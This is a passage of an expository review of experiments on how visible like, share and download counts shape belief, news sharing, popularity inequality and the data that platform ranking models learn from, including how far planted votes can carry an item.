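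Most of the conflict between the two studies disappears once we separate whether a count is shown from how high it is. Every article in Fakey displayed a number, so we can't use the game to learn how players would have behaved without one. An article showing 50 likes and shares may have tempted them less than the same article with no number, as the Yourfeed estimates suggest for false posts with low counts. The Fakey paper's title is about exposure to counts, but its data compare high counts with low ones. In both studies, higher counts led people to share more bad content.

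The studies disagree about whether a high number helps bad content more than good. In Fakey, the correlation was higher for unreliable sites (0.97) than for mainstream ones (0.66), but that doesn't tell us where the number had the larger effect. Avram and colleagues grouped the articles into bins by displayed number and used a rank correlation, which measures how steadily a rate rises from bin to bin and ignores how far it rises. Sharing rates of 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 per cent in four successive bins would give a correlation of 1. Rates of 10, 30, 25 and 40 per cent would give only 0.8, although the number matters far more in the second case.

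They also compared each player's behaviour at low, medium and high engagement counts. The test statistic for liking and sharing was again larger for unreliable sites (417, compared with 162 for mainstream ones), but the statistic for fact-checking was larger for mainstream articles (576, compared with 214 for unreliable ones). Fact-checking a mainstream article was a mistake in this game, so players also made some errors less often when the count was high.

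The game may also have changed how players interpreted the engagement count. Epstein and colleagues argue that a fact-check button on every article strongly reminds players to think about accuracy. Avram and colleagues accept that the button probably made players more suspicious, but see no reason why that would change how they responded to the count. It might, because players who earn points for spotting unreliable sources are looking for clues, and the count is one of the few on the screen.

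The Yourfeed experiment doesn't rule out a difference between true and false news either. Its estimate of that difference is 0.002 with a standard error of 0.004, so the effect of each log unit of shares on true news could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.018, compared with 0.008 for false news. The effect for false news could therefore be anywhere from less than half to four times the effect for true news. The two experiments also classified content differently. Epstein and colleagues classified individual headlines as true or false, while Avram and colleagues classified whole websites, and an unreliable site can publish a true story.

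### Likes, dislikes and belief

*How might a dislike option affect how people evaluate and engage*, a preprint, reports three experiments in which 1,084 participants saw true and false news with varying numbers of likes and dislikes. More likes made people slightly more inclined to believe a post, like it or share it. More dislikes made them less willing to like it but had no detectable effect on sharing. In the first experiment, more dislikes also reduced belief. When a post had many likes, only a large number of dislikes reduced belief.

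In these experiments, whether a news item was true had a large effect on whether participants believed it but only a small effect on their willingness to like or share it. The result for dislikes suggests that a platform can't rely on a visible dislike count to stop people from sharing false posts, even if the count makes them like those posts less.

Meta-analyses find that counts have a small average effect on belief. Wang, Chu and Huang, in *Do Bandwagon Cues Affect Credibility Perceptions?*, pooled 161 effects from 41 studies and found that signs of popularity made content slightly more credible. Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman (2026), in *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, included only experiments that had a control group without the cue. Credibility rose by about 0.31 standard deviations, averaged over social cues, such as likes, and source cues,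 such as verification badges. The effect varied significantly with the type of cue, so the average may not hold for counts alone. For sharing, Sun and Xie (2026), in *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?*, analysed 31 studies of several influences, including endorsement by others. The correlation between endorsement and the sharing of misinformation was 0.125, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in sharing.

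An average effect for misinformation alone doesn't measure discernment, since the same cue may help true posts just as much. Many experiments also can't separate the effect of showing a count from the effect of its size. Wang and Lu (2022), for instance, showed 267 Twitter users a false story about COVID-19 and found that they considered it more credible with engagement counts than without. But the counts were high, and low ones might have had no effect or made the story less credible.

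The type of engagement also matters. Molina, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Reading, Commenting and Sharing of Fake News*, showed 171 people a feed of eight stories, each in a real or false version and with a high or low number of likes. Real stories received more likes and false ones more comments. In a second study with 284 people, a high number of likes on a false story seemed to make some readers uneasy, which encouraged them to comment. Both samples are small, but the finding suggests a problem for a ranking model like X's, which in August gave a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like. A high like count could push a false story up the feed by drawing comments from people who doubt it.

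### Do newer experiments find the same thing?

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 address similar questions, but none repeats the comparison that produced the surprising result on Yourfeed.

Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, had 1,000 people rate 21 political headlines each. They randomly assigned each headline no, low, medium or high engagement. The level of engagement did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the headlines were (p = 0.19) or how willing they were to share them (p = 0.069). With about 21,000 ratings, the experiment would probably have detected a large effect. Hoq and colleagues suggest that the numbers may have seemed arbitrary outside a familiar platform.

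Their design differs from Yourfeed in ways that could hide an effect of showing counts. Each person saw a mix of headlines with and without engagement counts, so nobody saw a feed entirely free of them. Participants also had to judge the accuracy of every headline. If counts improve sharing by making people more thoughtful, they can add little when the task already requires thought. Finally, the analysis compared headlines by political leaning and did not separate true from false ones.

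Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*, did use a separate group without counts. They showed 165 people trivia statements styled as Instagram posts, such as "a beaver can fell more than 200 trees in a year", and asked whether each was true. Half saw no likes, and the rest saw either 500 to 2,000 or 20,000 to 80,000 likes on each post.

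Whether people saw likes had no significant effect on how often they judged statements true, but the number of likes did. Converting the published coefficients into percentages for statements that participants had not seen before gives the following:

| Likes on the post | Judged true |
|---|---|
| No count shown | 55% |
| 500 to 2,000 | 49% |
| 20,000 to 80,000 | 57% |

A low number made a statement less believable than no number, while a high one made it slightly more believable, if at all. These effects largely cancel out when we average over everyone who saw likes, which makes it look as if displaying them did nothing. A platform where most posts have few likes might therefore see a different effect from one where most have many. (Among statements that people had already read once, nearly 90 per cent were judged true whatever the number of likes.)

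We can't learn about discernment from this experiment, because Stump and colleagues deliberately chose statements too obscure for participants to tell which were true. It does show that people can respond to the size of a count even when, on average, showing a count makes no difference. On Yourfeed, both the size and the presence of counts mattered, and showing counts had an effect on discernment that nobody has yet explained.

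The strongest recent evidence on how much such cues affect people's choices concerns clicks. In September 2026, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, asked 204 Americans to choose one article from a list of ten on each of four political topics. They randomised the order of the articles and the number of likes and shares on each. Articles with the fewest likes received 7.2 per cent of clicks, and those with the most received 21 per cent. Articles at the bottom of the list received 7.8 per cent, and those at the top received 17.8 per cent.

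The displayed count therefore mattered at least as much as position, whereas Hogg and Lerman had found that position mattered more. The tasks were different, though. D'Ignazi and colleagues had participants pick exactly one article, so every click that a high count attracted was one that another article lost. They also widened the range of counts to make the differences more obvious. They had tested the same articles without counts on another 166 people, but six months earlier. They say their causal evidence concerns the size of the count, not the effect of showing it. They did not compare true and false articles.

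### Illustration: what a wider gap is worth

Suppose a platform wants to use sharing rates to tell a true post from a false one. Assume that each post is shared at exactly the average rate for its kind in the Yourfeed experiment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the platform must show each post to about

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / gap²

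viewers, where p is the average of the two sharing rates. Without counts, p is 0.059 and the gap is 0.0105, so each post needs about 7,900 viewers. With counts, p is 0.061 and the gap is 0.0255, and about 1,400 viewers are enough. The gap is 2.4 times as wide and enters the formula squared, so the platform needs only about a sixth of the sample.

However, people who see counts may copy one another, which makes each response less informative. In the feedback model, an influence weight of 0.25 doubles the variance. That would raise the number of viewers needed from 1,400 to 2,800, still only about a third of the number needed without counts. To cancel the benefit, the variance would have to grow almost sixfold, which happens in that model at an influence weight of about 0.41. But if counts made the gap only 1.4 times as wide, at the low end of the plausible range, doubling the variance would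 be enough to cancel the benefit.

The calculation makes the platform's task look easier than it is. Posts of the same kind differ greatly in appeal, so a dull true post may be shared less than an exciting false one however many people see them. The calculation also assumes nobody cheats. If someone buys enough shares to raise the false post's displayed total from 1 to 12, the gap shrinks from 2.55 points to 1.05, the same as without counts. At 20 displayed shares, the gap is less than 0.7 points, and the platform needs more than 20,000 viewers per post, nearly three times as many as if it had hidden the counts.

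## Over many users, does visible popularity end up following quality?

The news experiments showed participants counts that researchers had made up. On a platform, each choice changes the count that the next person sees, so a small effect on individual choices can grow into a large one. To find out whether popularity ends up following quality, researchers have to let a whole market develop, preferably more than once, because they can't tell from one run how much of the result was luck.

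### Eight copies of one music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran an experiment on a website called Music Lab, which offered 48 songs by practically unknown bands. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a site popular with American teenagers and young adults. They clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free.

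The site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else joined one of eight "worlds", where each song also displayed its number of downloads in that world. The worlds had the same songs, drew on the same pool of people and started from zero downloads. If the songs' popularity differed between worlds by more than chance would explain, it was because people had been influenced by one another's downloads.

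The two experiments had about 7,000 participants each. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant, so the displayed counts were the only sign of popularity. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, while the independent group saw the column in random order.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. To measure unpredictability, they took the difference between a song's shares in two worlds and averaged it over all pairs of worlds and all songs. If a song had 5 per cent of downloads in one world and 2 per cent in another, for instance, that pair would contribute 3 percentage points. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social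 Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, give the averages:

| | Gini, no counts | Gini, visible counts | Unpredictability, no counts | Unpredictability, visible counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (random order) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Second experiment (most downloaded first) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

The average song had a 2.1 per cent share, so a typical difference of 1.3 points between worlds is large. In both experiments, visible counts significantly increased inequality and unpredictability.

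The layout also clearly affected inequality. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), the Gini coefficient was between 0.28 and 0.42 in the unranked worlds and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the ranked ones. Unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher in the ranked worlds, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Participants in the unranked worlds had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7 per cent chance of listening to an average one. In the ranked worlds, those figures were almost 50 per cent and 5 per cent.

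We can convert unpredictability into the effective sample sizes of the feedback model. The 0.4 to 0.5 points in the independent groups are roughly what chance alone produces when two samples of 1,000 downloads are spread over 48 songs. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an error 1.6 times as large (0.8 instead of 0.5) means that 1,000 downloads in an unranked world gave about as precise an estimate of a song's share as 390 independent ones. In a ranked world, 1,000 downloads were equivalent to only about 100 independent ones. In the feedback model, these figures correspond to influence weights of about 0.3 for unranked worlds and slightly over 0.5 for ranked worlds. All of these figures are rough because the inputs are rounded.

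More participants might not have made outcomes much more predictable. Unpredictability had levelled off by the end of both experiments. Krumme and colleagues simulated the ranked market for 100,000 listens, compared with about 2,500 in each world of the real experiment. In the simulation, unpredictability fell only from 1.2 to 0.8 points with visible counts, but almost disappeared without them.

The comparison between the layouts has two weaknesses. The experiments ran one after the other and attracted different people (36 per cent of participants were women in the first and 74 per cent in the second), although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. More importantly, nobody saw the songs in order of popularity without also seeing the counts, so we know the effect of counts alone and of counts with ranking, but not of ranking alone.

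### How far did quality still matter?

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, which is close to private appeal. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

Salganik and Watts calculated how much knowing the songs' quality helps predict their shares in a ranked world. Guessing that every song gets an equal share gives a total error of 0.77, out of a maximum of 2. Using the shares from the independent group instead reduces the error by only 16 per cent, to 0.65.

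Yet better songs were more successful when averaged over many worlds, and a song's average rank across the eight unranked worlds correlated at 0.93 with its average rank across the eight ranked ones. Much of the harm was therefore noise, which differs from world to world and tends to cancel out in the average. A platform can't average out this noise because it has only one world.

In a smaller replication with 2,930 people, who were older and more international, quality mattered more. Knowing the independent shares reduced the prediction error by 38 per cent. Participants who saw counts listened to 7.2 songs on average, compared with 3.5 in the earlier ranked experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect that this extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed.

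However, the popularity of songs in one audience was almost useless for predicting their popularity in the other. Predicting a ranked world in the earlier experiment from one in the replication reduced the error by 2 per cent, while predicting in the opposite direction increased it by 3 per cent. Even the independent shares from the other audience were better predictors. A platform launching in a new country might therefore learn more from a small sample of people who see no counts than from its home charts.

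### Ranking by a rate instead of a total

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, asked whether listing items in a different order could make a market with visible popularity more predictable. They showed ten science stories to 1,621 unpaid participants recruited through Google ads. Each participant picked one story to read and then decided whether to recommend it. In some conditions, a bar beside each story showed how many recommendations it had compared with the leading story.

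One condition used what Abeliuk and colleagues call the popularity ranking, which lists stories by number of recommendations. Two others used a quality ranking, which lists stories by the share of their readers who recommended them. This ranking would put the loaf first in the earlier example of the loaf and the bagel.

Each condition had four separate worlds of about 100 people:

| Order of stories | Popularity bars | Gini | Share of recommendations for the top story |
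|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | Yes | 0.57 | 50% |
| By quality | Yes | 0.52 | 35% |
| By quality | No | 0.45 | 27% |
| Random | No | 0.35 | 19% |

With the bars visible, outcomes were significantly more predictable under the quality ranking than under the popularity ranking (p < 0.01). A different story won in each of the four popularity-ranked worlds, and two of those winners were of average or below-average quality. In the four worlds with a quality ranking and bars, two high-quality stories shared the wins. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that unpredictability depends on how a platform uses social influence and is not inherent in it. An earlier theoretical and simulation study, *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, similarly found that social influence increased expected downloads when the ranking was designed to maximise them.

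The experiment's design weakens this conclusion. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated quality from readers in all 16 worlds combined, so at any moment every quality-ranked world had the same order. Sharing an order makes the worlds more alike, even if the order is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a real platform would have to estimate quality from a single world, where past popularity could bias the estimate.

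Second, the experiment was too small to show that visible popularity did no harm under the quality ranking. Unpredictability was somewhat higher than in the random order without bars (p = 0.066), and Abeliuk and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 16 worlds per condition to confirm a difference that size. They also say that Music Lab listed songs by popularity, but only its second experiment did. In the first, the order was random, and visible counts still increased unpredictability from 0.5 to 0.8 points. Order seems able to greatly reduce the effect of visible popularity, but not to eliminate it.

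Hogg and Lerman did not detect even that remaining effect in their experiment with 100 science stories. They ran two worlds for each setting and correlated the votes between them. When the order was fixed, the correlation was 0.87 without counts and 0.90 with them. When the most recently voted-for story moved to the top, it was 0.78 without counts and 0.63 with them. Neither change was significant, although counts made the votes more unequal in both cases. With only two worlds per setting, they could easily have missed a moderate effect on predictability.

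### Do counts change what people try, or what they think of it?

Ranking items by recommendations per reader works only if people judge an item the same way whether or not it is popular. If a high count makes readers more likely to recommend a story after reading it, dividing recommendations by readers won't remove the count's influence.

Krumme and colleagues argue that in Music Lab the counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Their simulation based on this assumption closely matches the inequality and unpredictability observed in the experiment. They also point out that, among people who saw no counts, the songs most likely to be tried were not the ones most likely to be downloaded after listening, but this doesn't show how counts affect downloads. In the replication, participants who saw counts downloaded 19 per cent of the songs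 they heard, compared with 14 per cent for those who didn't. Those who saw counts may have been hearing better songs, or the counts may have swayed them.

Abeliuk and colleagues tested the question more directly and found that the share of readers who recommended a story did not differ significantly between the four conditions for any of the ten stories. But each story averaged only about 40 readers per condition, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. Hogg and Lerman, by contrast, found that people who opened a story were more likely to vote for it when counts were visible.

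The page design may explain why the results differ. In the experiment by Abeliuk and colleagues, the popularity bars were on the menu, and readers decided on a separate page that looked the same in every condition. Hogg and Lerman put the number on the voting button. Social networks also tend to put the like count right beside the heart. If this explanation is correct, likes per view will be less trustworthy on a social network than downloads per listen were in Music Lab.

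### How much popularity is too much?

The market that Ciampaglia and colleagues simulated shows when following popularity helps and when it does harm. Each of its 1,000 items has a quality q between 0 and 1 and starts with a popularity of 1. At each step, a user picks one item in one of two ways:

- With probability β, the user follows popularity. The chance of picking the item in place r of the popularity ranking is proportional to r^−α.
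- With probability 1 − β, the user follows quality. The chance of picking an item is proportional to q.

The chosen item's popularity goes up by one, the ranking updates, and the next user arrives. Ciampaglia and colleagues varied β from 0 to 1 and α from 0 to 3, running each combination 100 times. They measured the average quality of the items that users picked.

If everyone follows quality (β = 0), the average is 2/3, because users pick an item with a quality of 0.5 half as often as one with a quality of 1. If everyone follows popularity (β = 1), quality never enters the market and the average is 1/2. What happens in between depends on α, which determines how strongly popularity-followers concentrate on the top of the list. The percentages in this table follow from the formula:

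| α | Chance of picking the top item | Chance of picking one of the top ten | Effect of popularity on average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | Harmful |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | Helpful in moderation, best at β ≈ 0.3 |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% | Mostly harmful |

At α = 0, popularity-followers pick at random and add only noise. At α = 1, popularity can help because the ranking combines many people's judgements. If the ranking matched quality perfectly, popularity-followers would pick items with an average quality of 0.87, compared with 0.67 for users who judge for themselves. But each follower also adds a vote that contains no new judgement, so if there are too many followers, chance leads from the early steps distort the ranking. At α = 3, nearly all followers pick from the first few places, so the order settles before the users who follow quality can correct it.

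This fits the Music Lab replication, where people who explored more made success less random. But followers in the model never judge what they pick, while Music Lab participants listened to a song before deciding whether to download it. So the model probably understates how well popularity follows quality in markets where people try things first. It may be more accurate for a feed that counts every click or view as engagement. Users in the model also respond only to an item's place in the ranking, so hiding the counts would not change its results.

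### When fewer items get more clicks

In Music Lab, luck affected all songs in the same way, and rerunning the market would average much of it out. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) describes an error that would persist across reruns.

Suppose five articles discuss whether sourdough is healthier than ordinary bread. One says yes and four say no. Of 100 readers, 30 look for a yes, 30 look for a no, and 40 have no preference and click on whatever is at the top. The yes article gets 30 clicks from readers looking for a yes, while the four no articles split the other 30 and get 7 or 8 each. A popularity ranking then puts the yes article at the top, so it also gets the 40 readers with no preference and ends up with 70 clicks.

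Now suppose that four articles answer yes and one answers no. The no article ranks first and attracts the undecided readers, so the four yes articles share 30 clicks. The yes message gets less than half as much traffic from four articles as from one.

The example depends on two conditions. First, the rare message must have more supporters per article than the common one. With one yes article against four no articles, the yes camp must be more than a quarter of the size of the no camp. Second, enough undecided readers must automatically click on the top article. If fewer than three-eighths do, and the rest pick any of the five at random, the effect disappears.

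Germano and colleagues prove a more general version in which each step up the list multiplies the chance of a click by a fixed factor. They also assume that, without a ranking, undecided readers would split evenly between the two messages rather than among the articles. This gives the rare message extra help, because a lone article would start with half of those readers' clicks instead of a fifth. The sourdough example works without this assumption.

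They tested the idea on 786 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, using pictures of cats and dogs. Each worker said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither, then chose one of 20 buttons to see a picture. The dog buttons started at the bottom. For half of the groups the order stayed fixed, and for the other half the most clicked buttons moved to the top. Germano and colleagues don't mention any visible click counts, so the effect seems to come from the order alone. The table gives the share of clicks that went to dogs:

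| Dog pictures out of 20 | Fixed order | Most clicked first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

When pictures were ranked by popularity, three dog pictures attracted more clicks than seventeen did. Dog people made up 55 per cent of both groups, so a difference in taste can't explain this. The group with eight dog pictures breaks the pattern, probably because 65 per cent of its members happened to be dog people. Each figure comes from a single run with about 100 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, in simulations with the fitted model and the same mix of people, the three pictures also got a much larger share than the seventeen (76 per cent compared with 46).

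A model trained on these clicks could learn opposite preferences between dog and cat pictures from people with the same tastes. In the ranked group with three dog pictures, the average dog picture got 14 times as many clicks as the average cat picture, but in the ranked group with seventeen, it got a fifth as many.

Germano and colleagues also warn that removing some sources of false news might increase the total traffic to the rest. Suppose four articles are for sourdough and four are against it. Each gets 7 or 8 clicks from its supporters, so chance determines which side gets the top place and the undecided readers' clicks. If the platform deletes three of the articles for sourdough, the remaining one gets 30 clicks from its supporters and takes the top place, and the undecided readers bring its total to 70. This assumes that people who want the message move to the remaining article instead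 of leaving.

### What a ranking model would learn from these markets

The studies differ in whether people saw counts, whether popularity determined the order, or both. This affects what goes wrong when a ranking model trains on the resulting data:

| Study | Visible counts | Order set by popularity | Problem for a model trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music Lab, first experiment | Yes | No | Responses partly repeat one another, so the model is too confident |
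| Music Lab, second experiment, and the popularity ranking of Abeliuk and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The same problem is worse, and unpopular items get few trials |
| Quality ranking of Abeliuk and colleagues, with bars | Yes | No | Totals still exaggerate differences, but rates may remain usable |
| Model of Ciampaglia and colleagues | No | Yes | Early luck can look like quality |
| Cats and dogs of Germano and colleagues | No | Yes | Estimates for a type of item depend on how many such items there are |

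More data of the same kind would not reliably solve any of these problems. Hiding the platform's counts would help with the first and partly with the second, but the last two would remain.

*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how convincing the resulting data can look. It simulates 1,000 users of a social network over 30 days. When users open the feed, they see up to 12 posts from the past 36 hours and pick one at random to react to or comment on. No post is better than any other, and users never respond to a displayed count.

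When the feed ranked all posts by engagement, only 1.8 per cent of them appeared in anyone's feed, compared with 38.5 per cent when it put the newest first. The correlation between a post's engagement in its first two hours and its later exposure was 0.98. A trained model could therefore predict almost perfectly which posts would do well, even though the posts did not differ in quality.

The problem was smaller when the feed reserved up to 60 per cent of its places for accounts the user followed and ranked posts by engagement within each part. About 74 per cent of posts then appeared in at least one feed, and the correlation peaked at about 0.77. But the extra exposure went mainly to creators with the most connections. Morini and colleagues stress that the size of these effects depends on settings such as feed length. In larger simulated networks, the follower graph no longer reduced the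 concentration.

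## How far does fake engagement go when the counts are visible?

In the markets described so far, inferior items got ahead by luck, but anyone who can buy likes can create an early lead on purpose. The feedback model gives a first idea of how long such a lead lasts and how much longer it lasts when users can see the counts.

### Ten planted votes

Suppose a website asks people to choose between two loaves, A and B. If the vote counts were hidden, 48 per cent would choose A and 52 per cent B. Before anyone arrives, A's baker adds ten fake votes for A. A's share of the votes, x, starts at 1, which is 0.52 above the 0.48 it would get with the counts hidden.

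In the feedback model, the expected gap between x and private appeal shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−(1−s), where n is the number of votes and s is the influence weight. Here n starts at 10, so

gap after n votes ≈ 0.52 × (10/n)^(1−s)

With hidden counts (s = 0), the gap is about 0.005 after 1,000 real choices (n = 1,010), so A has 48.5 per cent of the votes. With visible counts and s = 0.5, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. It is still about 0.052 after the same number of choices, so A has 53.2 per cent and appears to be the better loaf.

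A loses its false lead when x falls to 0.5. The gap is then 0.02, a twenty-sixth of what it was at the start. This happens at n = 10 × 26 = 260 with hidden counts and at n = 10 × 26² = 6,760 with visible counts. (The power rule is an approximation, and multiplying out the steps gives about 6,930.) The result depends heavily on s. At s = 0.3, the rough estimate for the unranked worlds of Music Lab, the lead would end near choice 1,050.

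Individual contests vary around these averages by chance. After 1,000 choices, A would lead in about one in six contests if counts were hidden, and in about five in six if they were visible and s = 0.5.

The visible count also makes the damage harder to undo. By the thousandth choice, nearly 50 more people have chosen A than would have without the count. These are real people with real accounts, so nothing marks their votes as suspect in a ranking model's training data. If the website deletes the ten planted votes at this point, A still has almost 53 per cent, compared with 48 per cent when the counts are hidden.

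A baker who keeps planting votes never has to let the lead fade. If a constant fraction f of all votes is fake, the gap settles at

f(1 − a) / (1 − (1 − f)s)

About one vote in 26 must be fake to keep A level with B permanently if counts are hidden, and about one in 51 if they are visible and s is 0.5. In this example, showing the count roughly halves the share of fake votes needed.

### What one vote does

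The model assumes that people follow planted votes as readily as real ones. People usually can't tell the difference, and in several field experiments, planted votes have attracted more votes.

The best-known experiment is by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013). Over five months, they took 101,281 comments on a news-aggregation site and randomly gave some a single up-vote and others a single down-vote. According to MIT News, the next viewer was 32 per cent more likely to vote up a comment with a planted up-vote than an untreated one. Comments with a planted up-vote finished with ratings 25 per cent higher on average and were 30 per cent more likely to end up with a very high rating.

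Down-votes attracted more down-votes, but they also led other people to up-vote the comment in its defence. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the two reactions cancelled out in the long-run ratings. A cheat on that site could therefore promote a comment more easily than demote a rival's.

Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind Music Lab, asked at the time whether this bias towards the positive was specific to the site. It may have been. Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger planted random votes on Reddit, and *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports a different pattern:

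| | Effect of an up-vote on final rating | Effect of a down-vote on final rating |
|---|---|---|
| News site, comments | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Reddit, posts | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit, comments | No positive effect | −37% |

On Reddit, a single down-vote had a much larger effect on a comment than a single up-vote, possibly because votes there also affect where a comment appears. A comment that starts with a down-vote may sink to where few people see it, so fewer people can correct the vote. If so, part of the effect comes from the comment's position and would remain even if Reddit hid the scores.

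Muchnik and colleagues also examined why people followed the votes. Planted votes drew attention to a comment and led more people to rate it. They also changed the proportion of up-votes within the same groups of users, and Taylor concludes that at least some people changed their opinion. Changed opinions are worse for a ranking model than added attention, because the votes that result partly repeat the planted vote.

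Up-votes led to herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, general news or "fun". Nobody predicted this split, and some topics may have had too few comments to show an effect.

### Does a larger push work better?

People who buy engagement seldom stop at one like. In 2014, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues published field experiments that compared different amounts of planted success. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, quotes their results at length. They began by giving randomly chosen people or projects on four websites a single boost:

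| Website | Sample | Boost | Later average without boost | Later average with boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 projects | A donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

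The later averages exclude the boost itself. On Wikipedia, the fourth website, productive editors who received an award from the researchers later received more awards from other editors. The result was weakest for petitions. According to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), 66 per cent of the boosted petitions gained another signature, compared with 52 per cent of the others, but the difference in average signatures was not significant (p = 0.079).

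The researchers then varied the number of planted donors on Kickstarter projects. Without a planted donor, 32 per cent of projects attracted a real one. One planted donor raised this to 74 per cent and four raised it to 87 per cent, but the difference between one and four was not significant. Planted donors did not noticeably increase the number of projects that reached their funding goal.

These diminishing returns limit how far a false lead can grow. They also suggest that a small push, which is harder to detect, produces most of the effect. The evidence for diminishing returns is less firm than it may sound, however. Projects with four planted donors received 1.91 times as many later donations as those with one. That difference wasn't significant either, but with so few donations per project, the experiment could have missed a real effect of that size.

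A follow-up with petitions came closer to isolating the effect of the displayed number. For *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) posted 400 petitions about economic inequality on Change.org. They wrote eight for each US state, combining four tax proposals with a moral or an economic argument. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it. None of these totals was high enough to put a petition on the site's "Popular" list, so extra signatures could have an effect only if people saw them.

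Among people who signed just one of the petitions, the average number of later signatures rose from 0.47 with 5 initial signatures to 0.81 with 59. The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but van de Rijt and colleagues calculate that each real signature gained took about 150 planted ones. They conclude that visible popularity may play only a minor role in whether petitions succeed.

That calculation understates the count's influence, because hardly anyone was interested in the petitions already. In relative terms, signatures from these people rose by 72 per cent. But most signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions (one person signed 321), and including them reduces the rise to 9 per cent, which is not significant. Either way, displaying the count did little for a petition that few people saw.

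### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts tried a far larger manipulation in a 2008 experiment with the Music Lab songs. In two worlds, they let participants download songs for a while and then inverted the chart. They swapped the positions and displayed download counts of the most and least downloaded songs, then those of the second and forty-seventh, and so on through all 48. Later participants' downloads then added to the false counts.

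The inversion led participants to download the worse songs more often than their quality warranted, but it did not simply reverse the songs' popularity. People had to scroll to the end of the list to find the song that had originally been first, yet among the second half of the later participants it was already ahead of the song that had been last, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

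### When does a false lead sustain itself?

These downloads come from a reanalysis by van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. He accepts that people follow counts but argues that they rarely follow them closely enough to keep an inferior item in front. For lock-in, a false lead must reproduce itself:

P(next person chooses A) ≥ A's share of choices so far

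Suppose 15 per cent of people prefer A, but 95 per cent of the first choices happen to be for A. If the next group's choices fall halfway between their own preferences and the count, 55 per cent of them choose A. That majority is clear evidence of social influence, but it is lower than 95 per cent, so A's share of the count falls. If the second group is as large as the first, the share falls to 75 per cent, and the group after that sees a weaker signal.

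Going halfway means an influence weight, s, of 0.5. In the feedback model, a false lead never meets van de Rijt's condition for lock-in if s is below 1. Lock-in therefore requires something the model leaves out, such as the jump that Gelastopoulos and colleagues found when an option takes the lead.

Van de Rijt checked the condition against earlier experiments in which researchers had artificially promoted an option that was no better than the alternative, or worse:

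| Experiment | Promoted option's share of earlier choices | Its share of the next choices |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the length of a line, everyone before was wrong | 100% | 37% |
| The same, but one person was right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which urn a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same, with a smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Signing petitions | 99% | 52% |
| Donating on Kickstarter, four planted donors against none | 100% | 89% |
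| Rating reviews on Epinions, four planted ratings against none | 100% | 54% |
| Rating two glasses of the same wine | 100% | 66% |
| Preferring wine with added vinegar to wine without | 88% | 17% |

The first two rows are from Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments, in which actors gave an obviously wrong answer before the real participant spoke. In every row, the later share is lower than the earlier one. Van de Rijt takes this as evidence that the false leads would have kept shrinking.

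The table doesn't give us much information about how quickly they would have shrunk, though. Four of the comparisons involve options of equal quality (the petitions, the Kickstarter projects, the reviews and the identical wines). If we assume people would choose each option half the time without counts, the feedback model gives influence weights of roughly 0.04 for petitions, 0.08 for reviews, 0.32 for wine and 0.78 for Kickstarter. At 0.78, a lead keeps more than a third of its size while the number of choices grows a hundredfold. The Kickstarter projects in the first experiment averaged one to three later donations, so most would never have come close to correcting the lead.

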